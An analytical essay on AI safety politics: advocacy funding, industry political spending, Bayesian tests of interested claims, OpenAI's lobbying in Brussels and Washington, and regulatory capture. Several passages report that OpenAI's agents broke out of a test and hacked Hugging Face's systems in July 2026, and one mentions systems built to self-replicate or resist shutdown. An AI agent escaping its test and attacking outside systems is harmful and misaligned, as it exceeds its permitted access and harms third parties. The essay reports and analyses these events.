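David Robinson, who used to work on safety transparency at OpenAI, argues that AI companies use far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarizes his essay. Redundancy means having several protections, so that one failure does not cause a disaster. It is especially valuable when nobody fully trusts any one of them. Ignorance is therefore a reason to apply known measures more carefully.

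Advocates who argue from both neglect and ignorance make two kinds of demands. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, addresses neglect by calling for independent oversight of highly autonomous systems and honest accounts of what models can do. It would also forbid systems that nobody can yet make safe, namely those whose design lets them replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

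A bill in Congress may end up with a similar mixture. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, so asking for more may reduce support for the bill.

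### Philanthropists, hype and present harms

Critics also ask what advocates gain. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics told Politico that this network drew attention to speculative catastrophes and that the rules it favoured could help leading AI companies.

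When a few foundations pay for much of a movement, their opinions affect which problems advocates work on, just as they do in research. An organization may also hesitate to criticize a funder's friends or investments. But advocates who want strict rules have few other large donors, because the companies they want to regulate have little reason to fund them. The reporting was a good reason to demand disclosure and look for neglected problems, but it did not show that the fellows' advice was wrong.

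Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims and presents them as dangers. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* links the term to Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta's supposed "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can make people buy anything is repeating what Meta tells its investors. Vice applied the idea to talk of human extinction, which can make an AI company's product sound extraordinarily powerful.

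Criti-hype is a greater danger for campaigns that argue from ignorance. The Statement on Superintelligence assumes that companies may soon build superintelligence, which the companies also tell investors. A campaign about a missing risk assessment doesn't need that assumption, because the company promised the assessment regardless of how impressive its model is.

The accusation is weaker when the evidence comes from someone other than the seller. Hugging Face detected the July attack and disclosed it before OpenAI, which had the most obvious interest in boasting about its models, identified them as the cause. A halt also wouldn't help sales, though the warnings might still help a company that doesn't expect one.

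Vinsel also complains that some harms are neglected. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, describes his 2024 argument that academics who denounce technology's harms often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet. He was criticizing researchers, but campaigners also have limited time and money, so a group that spends a year on superintelligence cannot spend it on discrimination or sexual deepfakes.

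Some campaigns do both. FLI agreed in March 2026 to work with Florida's government on harms from companion chatbots, including training for crisis counsellors, though this does not show that it divides its effort well. Still, many accountability measures, such as incident reports and whistleblower protection, could help against both present and future harms if legislators defined incidents broadly enough.

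### The industry's money

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wants national AI rules that override state laws. It said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards, said by the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic is its best-known donor.

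| | For lighter, national rules | For stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
| Money it said it had raised | $125 million | More than $80 million |
| Spending on congressional races by 20 October 2026, in CNBC's count | About $34 million | About $39 million |
| Spending by late October, in PaidForPolitics' count | About $36 million | About $25.6 million |

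UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* and *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* relay the two counts, which differ on which side spent more, probably because they include different groups. Neither count supports the picture of poor campaigners facing a rich industry. But the table leaves out Meta, which had announced $65 million for two political groups of its own working on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

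Both sides also take money from donors they do not name. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, lists $80.8 million in contributions to Leading the Future's main committees. Some of the claimed $125 million may have gone to an affiliate, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. On the other side, the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported $20 million from Anthropic and millions more from anonymous donors. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put Anthropic's share at half of the $80 million, which would be $40 million, twice the Los Angeles Times' figure. A group that demands transparency from AI companies should be able to explain the discrepancy.

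The industry's spending rarely helps voters judge either claim about AI safety. Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity that might not mention AI at all. Its opponents' advertisements were often just as generic. A candidate who wins with such help may feel grateful to a donor whose views on AI voters never heard.

Spending did not reliably win elections. In a New York primary, Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. A committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost 39% to 35%. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of the competitive candidates Leading the Future supported lost in November. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports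 that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Wiener won a seat in Congress. However, even a losing campaign can frighten other legislators, and election results don't measure that effect.

Anthropic's donations deserve the same suspicion as Brockman's, since both donors have a large financial interest in the rules. Such donations may also affect which claim advocates make. Public First asks for more government oversight, which Anthropic can accept while continuing to build AI. A group that wants Anthropic to stop building is much less likely to get $20 million from it. Company money could therefore make campaigns about neglect more prominent than campaigns about ignorance, even if everyone who takes the money is sincere.

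## Testing whether interest or evidence shaped a claim

Nearly everyone in this debate benefits from what they claim, so ignoring every speaker with a stake would leave few people to listen to. A listener can instead ask how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false.

### What an interested speaker's word is worth

A listener can use Bayes' rule to answer that question. She starts with the odds she gave the claim before hearing the speaker. She multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that he would make it if it were false. The product is her new odds.

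Suppose a reader thinks a developer's safeguards are as likely to work as to fail, so her odds are 1 to 1. The developer announces that they work. It would do so with a probability of 0.9 if they worked and 0.6 if they didn't, because the announcement helps sales either way. Her odds that they work become 1.5 to 1, a probability of only 0.6. Suppose instead that the developer announces that its safeguards fail. Few companies would volunteer this, so the probability of the announcement might be 0.3 if they failed and 0.03 if they worked. Her odds that they fail become 10 to 1, a probability of about 0.91.

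| What the developer does | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a convenient claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Doesn't make the convenient claim | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Makes a claim against its interest | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Doesn't make the claim against its interest | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

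On these numbers, a listener learns more when a company gives no reassurance than when it gives one. If a company that would normally boast about its safeguards says nothing about them, the listener's belief that they work falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A company's silence about a weakness is much less informative, because most companies would keep quiet about one anyway.

Agreement among interested speakers adds evidence for a claim only if they reached their views separately. If three developers made the convenient claim independently, belief in it would rise from 0.6 after the first to 0.77 after the third, but it would stay at 0.6 if the other two were repeating the first. The business groups that cited members of Congress against SB 1047 were closer to repeating a view than to reaching one independently.

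In real disputes these probabilities are guesses, and a hostile listener can choose numbers that confirm her suspicions. Three tests make the guesses less arbitrary: whether the speaker tells different audiences the same thing, whether his position changes when the evidence does, and whether he loses anything by making the claim.

### Cheap talk and costly acts

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when an informed speaker faces no direct penalty for what he says, a listener can learn less from him the further apart their aims are.

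Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the company knows the number. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger, while the company wants them 10 points less strict. If the regulator believed the company's exact figures, the company would report 60 when the truth was 70, so she can't rely on them.

She can still believe a rough report. Suppose the company says "high" if the danger is above 70 and "low" otherwise, and she responds with the middle of each range, 85 or 35. At a danger of 80 the company would like rules of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it honestly says "high". At a danger of 60 it would like 50, so it honestly says "low". If the gap between them were 5 points instead of 10, the company could credibly use three categories. At 25 points or more, she would learn nothing from it. (These figures assume that each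 side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the rules it wants.)

In this example, "low" covers everything from 0 to 70, so the regulator shouldn't take it to mean the danger is small. An alarm from the same company would be much more precise.

A speaker can make a claim more credible by taking an action that would hurt him more if the claim were false. Suppose a developer promises to forfeit $100 million if outside attackers break its safeguards within a year, and being believed is worth $20 million to it. Good safeguards have a 5% chance of being broken, so the promise would cost $5 million on average and be worth making. Bad ones have an 80% chance, so it would cost $80 million on average, more than the developer would gain. A listener can therefore trust a company that makes this promise.

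A company would pay the same $20 million for advertisements whether or not its safeguards worked, so the spending would show only that the company wanted people to believe they worked. Lobbying budgets are uninformative for the same reason.

### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and he spent the following weeks calling for global regulation in capitals around the world. That June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had privately tried to weaken the EU's AI Act, based on documents TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

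Three OpenAI employees, worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight, met Commission officials in June 2022. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and the freedom to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long assessment.

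The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views in 2022, that it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that both the Act and the company's public statements about AI had changed since. This is a fairly good answer, because the white paper came eight months before Altman's testimony and concerned a weaker model. A company can consistently want licences for the most powerful systems and light rules for GPT-3. Altman was also open about his dislike of the Act. He told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, though he later withdrew the warning.

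The white paper is harder to defend. In it, OpenAI called its approach to reducing risk "industry-leading", then complained that the draft might put all its general-purpose systems in the high-risk category despite these measures. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said the company boasted about its safety work but refused when legislators proposed making that work the legal minimum. Two years later, OpenAI used its existing practice the same way to argue against SB 1047. But a Commission source told Perrigo that at the June meeting OpenAI's staff never explicitly asked for lighter rules in return for their safety efforts, so Leufer's interpretation relies mostly on the white paper presenting the safety claim and the complaint together.

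A fair test of consistency compares statements about the same systems at about the same time. If OpenAI had privately opposed licences for its most powerful models in June 2023, that would have been a clear contradiction. The documents TIME published show no such opposition. They show a company defending its interests in Brussels, and are weaker evidence that Altman was insincere in Washington.

### Did OpenAI's positions follow the evidence?

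| Date | What OpenAI asked for | What had recently changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Federal licences for the most powerful systems | ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, and no licensing law was close to passing |
| August 2024 | Rejection of SB 1047, in favour of federal action | The bill was close to a final vote |
| August 2025 | California's acceptance of European or federal agreements as compliance | OpenAI had announced that it would sign the European code, and California was considering new rules |
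| August 2026 | Stricter duties in SB 53, including monitoring during training | OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules | The attack had embarrassed OpenAI, and several states had passed their own laws |

Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI came to ask for lighter regulation, while its models became more capable and researchers found no reliable way to establish that they were safe. New evidence about safety is therefore a poor explanation for the change. A better explanation is that Altman recommended licences when no law was imminent, whereas the later letters concerned bills that California might pass.

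OpenAI could answer that opposing SB 1047, a state bill, was no reversal because it had always preferred federal rules. That explains its opposition, but not why it instead endorsed federal bills with no duty to test models, let alone a licensing requirement.

The Hugging Face attack was new evidence, because before July 2026 a sceptic could say that an AI agent breaking out of a test and into another company's systems was hypothetical. OpenAI's new requests for monitoring and prompt warnings also matched what had gone wrong, whereas a company that cared only about its reputation could have asked for something vaguer.

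But the attack also put OpenAI under political and commercial pressure to ask for stricter rules. Suppose the probability of asking for them within two months was 0.8 for a company that followed the evidence and 0.6 for one that merely responded to pressure. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, OpenAI's request raises the probability that it followed the evidence only from 0.5 to 0.57.

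OpenAI's actions before the attack might help to separate the explanations. If The New York Times was right that the company had ignored staff concerns about security for months, it had some of the evidence before the public did and changed its position only after the attack. That makes pressure a more likely explanation, but it doesn't settle the matter, because staff warnings are weaker evidence than an actual break-in. But OpenAI also paused some of its training after the attack, which delayed its own products, so the pause is better evidence of real concern than a letter to legislators.

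OpenAI signed the voluntary White House accord 20 days after writing that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. A company can consistently accept a weak agreement while asking for a strong law. If OpenAI stopped asking for the law once public attention faded, that would be stronger evidence that interest shaped its claim.

### Statements against interest

American courts sometimes admit second-hand statements that damaged the person who made them, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that this rule covers only the damaging parts of a confession. If a suspect confesses to a crime but says somebody else planned it, the confession doesn't make the claim about the planner more credible. The same distinction is useful for judging statements about AI.

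| Statement | Cost to the speaker | Possible gain | Is it against interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI said its own models had attacked Hugging Face | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits | Credit for candour | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues reported that the ETHICS benchmark mostly tracks general ability | A team member had helped create it | Support for their broader criticism | Yes |
| Rif Saurous of METR said auditors felt pressure to please laboratories | Doubts about METR's independence | State rules that protect evaluators | Mostly |
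| Anthropic said it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold | Less trust in its tests | A reason to drop its pledge to pause | Only in part |
| OpenAI asked for mandatory rules | A duty to comply | Similar costs for its rivals | Not clearly |
| Chief executives warn that AI could cause a catastrophe | Stricter regulation | A reputation for powerful products | Not clearly |

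OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that its models carried out the attack, because a company would almost never falsely admit to that. It is weaker evidence that the company is candid, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

Anthropic's statement should be divided, as the court divided confessions, into the parts that hurt the speaker and the parts that help. Its admission that the tests were inconclusive deserves extra weight because it undermines the company's own assurances. Its conclusion that Anthropic should no longer promise to pause was convenient for the company, so it should be judged on the arguments given for it. Statements by advocates and politicians should be divided the same way. The state legislators who said their own laws were not enough made a damaging admission, but their call for further action also served their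 cause.

### What commenters cite to regulators

Published letters are a small part of what companies tell governments. US federal agencies generally publish proposed rules and invite written comments, which they must consider before making the rules final. Wealthy companies might exploit this process by submitting more technical information than anyone else can match, a practice scholars call information capture.

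In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of whether interest or evidence shaped comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and selected 40 dockets (official files on a proposed rule or request for information) that were clearly about AI and had led to a government response. From 13,698 comments, they removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, as well as unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-copies from letter-writing campaigns, which left 2,664. However, the paper's appendix groups the same 2,664 comments into only 26 dockets.

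The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each citation and the sentence it supported. They gave it separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists, and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. Of the passages it extracted, 80% to 82% were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of those it should have.

They then sorted the citations into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites. Simple rules, such as looking for a web address ending in .gov, were enough for most. For the rest, Claude Opus 5 searched the web and identified the source. When the researchers checked 623 of its high-confidence answers, 620 were right.

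| Commenter | Citations, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organizations | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Businesses | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.62 |

Businesses cited websites far more often than research, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That conclusion is sensible for public comments, but as the researchers point out, companies can still influence officials through lobbying, testimony and the press.

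The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as the food industry had done in an earlier study of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Instead, 38 organizations, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for about 55% of all self-citations. Of the businesses' self-citations, 64% were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a question for further study.

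Some of their interpretations go too far. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen a regulator's choices, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a group can cite varied sources in support of a single demand. They also suggest that businesses cite few sources despite the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which may be a delaying tactic. But the citation count doesn't show whether the businesses that cited little were the ones calling for more evidence.

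The study also doesn't code claims of ignorance. If a company wrote that AI safety is too young for regulation without citing anything, and a professor cited 20 papers to make the same point, the study would count the professor as supplying more evidence but wouldn't record that the two agreed. To learn whether interests affect such claims, researchers would have to mark each comment that calls safety unapplied or unsolved and record what rule its author wanted. Many organizations commented more than once, so researchers could also check whether they told different agencies different things.

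A study of comments on e-cigarette regulation comes closer to this design. In 2014 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to regulate e-cigarettes and asked for comments on matters including flavours. In *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017) compared the sources that supporters and opponents of flavour regulation used in key comments. Opponents relied more on sources that had not been peer reviewed and had conflicts of interest.

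Hemmerich and colleagues grouped commenters by what they wanted, so they could connect the quality of the evidence to a position on the rule. Tran and colleagues grouped them by type of organization, so a business that wanted regulation counted together with one that opposed it. But even the e-cigarette study can't show that opponents chose weak sources dishonestly, because people who disagree with most published research will have fewer peer-reviewed papers to cite, whatever their motives.

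### What it takes to prove capture

Better evidence about comments would still not show that the comments changed a rule. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a company's comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for anyone who claims that an industry has captured its regulator. The accuser should:

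- give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

They use a letter from 1892 to illustrate the problem. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways, because it would increasingly take the industry's view. Scholars have often quoted this as proof of capture. But Olney was only predicting what the commission would do, so his letter is not evidence that it did so. Carpenter's own chapter, *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), makes a similar point about statistics, which is that a decision that matches an industry's wishes may also match the public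 interest.

OpenAI's success in Brussels meets only part of this standard. The white paper shows that the company lobbied and what it wanted, and the amendment was dropped. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so it is uncertain how much OpenAI affected the outcome. An accuser would also have to show that the public would have been better off if the law had classified all systems like GPT-3 as high risk.

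The removal of yearly audits from SB 53 is a stronger case. A legislative committee listed it among changes that responded to opponents' concerns, which is much better evidence of their influence than an outcome that merely matches what they wanted. The state's experts had also recommended outside verification, so an accuser could cite their report as an account of the public interest. Intent is the hardest part to prove, because Carpenter and Moss require the industry to have knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, and a trade association that sincerely thought the audits would be worthless would not meet that requirement.

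Even if somebody proved intent, this would probably be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which regulation serves the public less well than it could but still better than no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the rules. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the purposes written into statutes. That works for an agency applying a law but is less helpful here, because companies are accused of influencing the law itself.

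Carpenter and Moss admit that the standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. Coglianese argues in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that people make so many because what they see as capture depends on their definition, their values and what they assume would have happened otherwise. That fits the opposite complaints of David Sacks and the AI Now Institute.

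### Sincere people, selected views

An interest can also bias a whole field without making anyone lie or change their mind. Imagine 100 researchers, half of whom think AI safety is mostly unsolved and half of whom think companies neglect good solutions. A funder who finds the first view more persuasive funds 40 researchers who hold it and 10 who don't. A survey of the funded researchers would then find that 80% consider safety mostly unsolved.

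Companies select people too. Someone who thinks nobody should build advanced AI is unlikely to apply to a company that is building it, and an employee who comes to that view may leave. The staff's opinions therefore partly reflect who was willing to work there.

Selection can also distort testimony. Suppose a laboratory has ten safety researchers who judge a new model independently. Each has an 80% chance of calling it safe if it is safe and a 20% chance of calling it safe if it is dangerous. A legislator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is safe. If she hears from one researcher chosen at random, who calls it safe, she should raise her estimate to 80%. But if the laboratory picks the witness, it can almost certainly find a researcher who calls a safe model safe, and it has an 89% chance of finding one who sincerely says the same about a dangerous model. She should then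 raise her estimate only to about 53%.

An analysis by Abeba Birhane and others of 100 influential machine learning papers published between 2008 and 2019 found that the papers emphasized performance far more than user rights or ethical principles. Casper and colleagues cite this analysis and argue that a research community with these priorities will tend to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. The analysis doesn't show whether funding caused the emphasis, since people may have entered the field because they already cared about performance.

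Agreement within a selected group can still be good evidence. Researchers may enter AI safety because the evidence persuaded them that it was unsolved, just as a doctor may specialize in a disease after seeing how badly existing treatments work. A reviewer can check for this by comparing what people believed before and after they were hired or funded, or by asking qualified people outside the field to review the same evidence.

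The tests for insincerity won't detect this problem, because a researcher whom a funder chose for her views may tell every audience the same thing, keep her position under pressure and turn down better-paid work for it. Legislators could reduce the effect of such selection on testimony by choosing at random which of a company's safety researchers to question, instead of letting the company choose.
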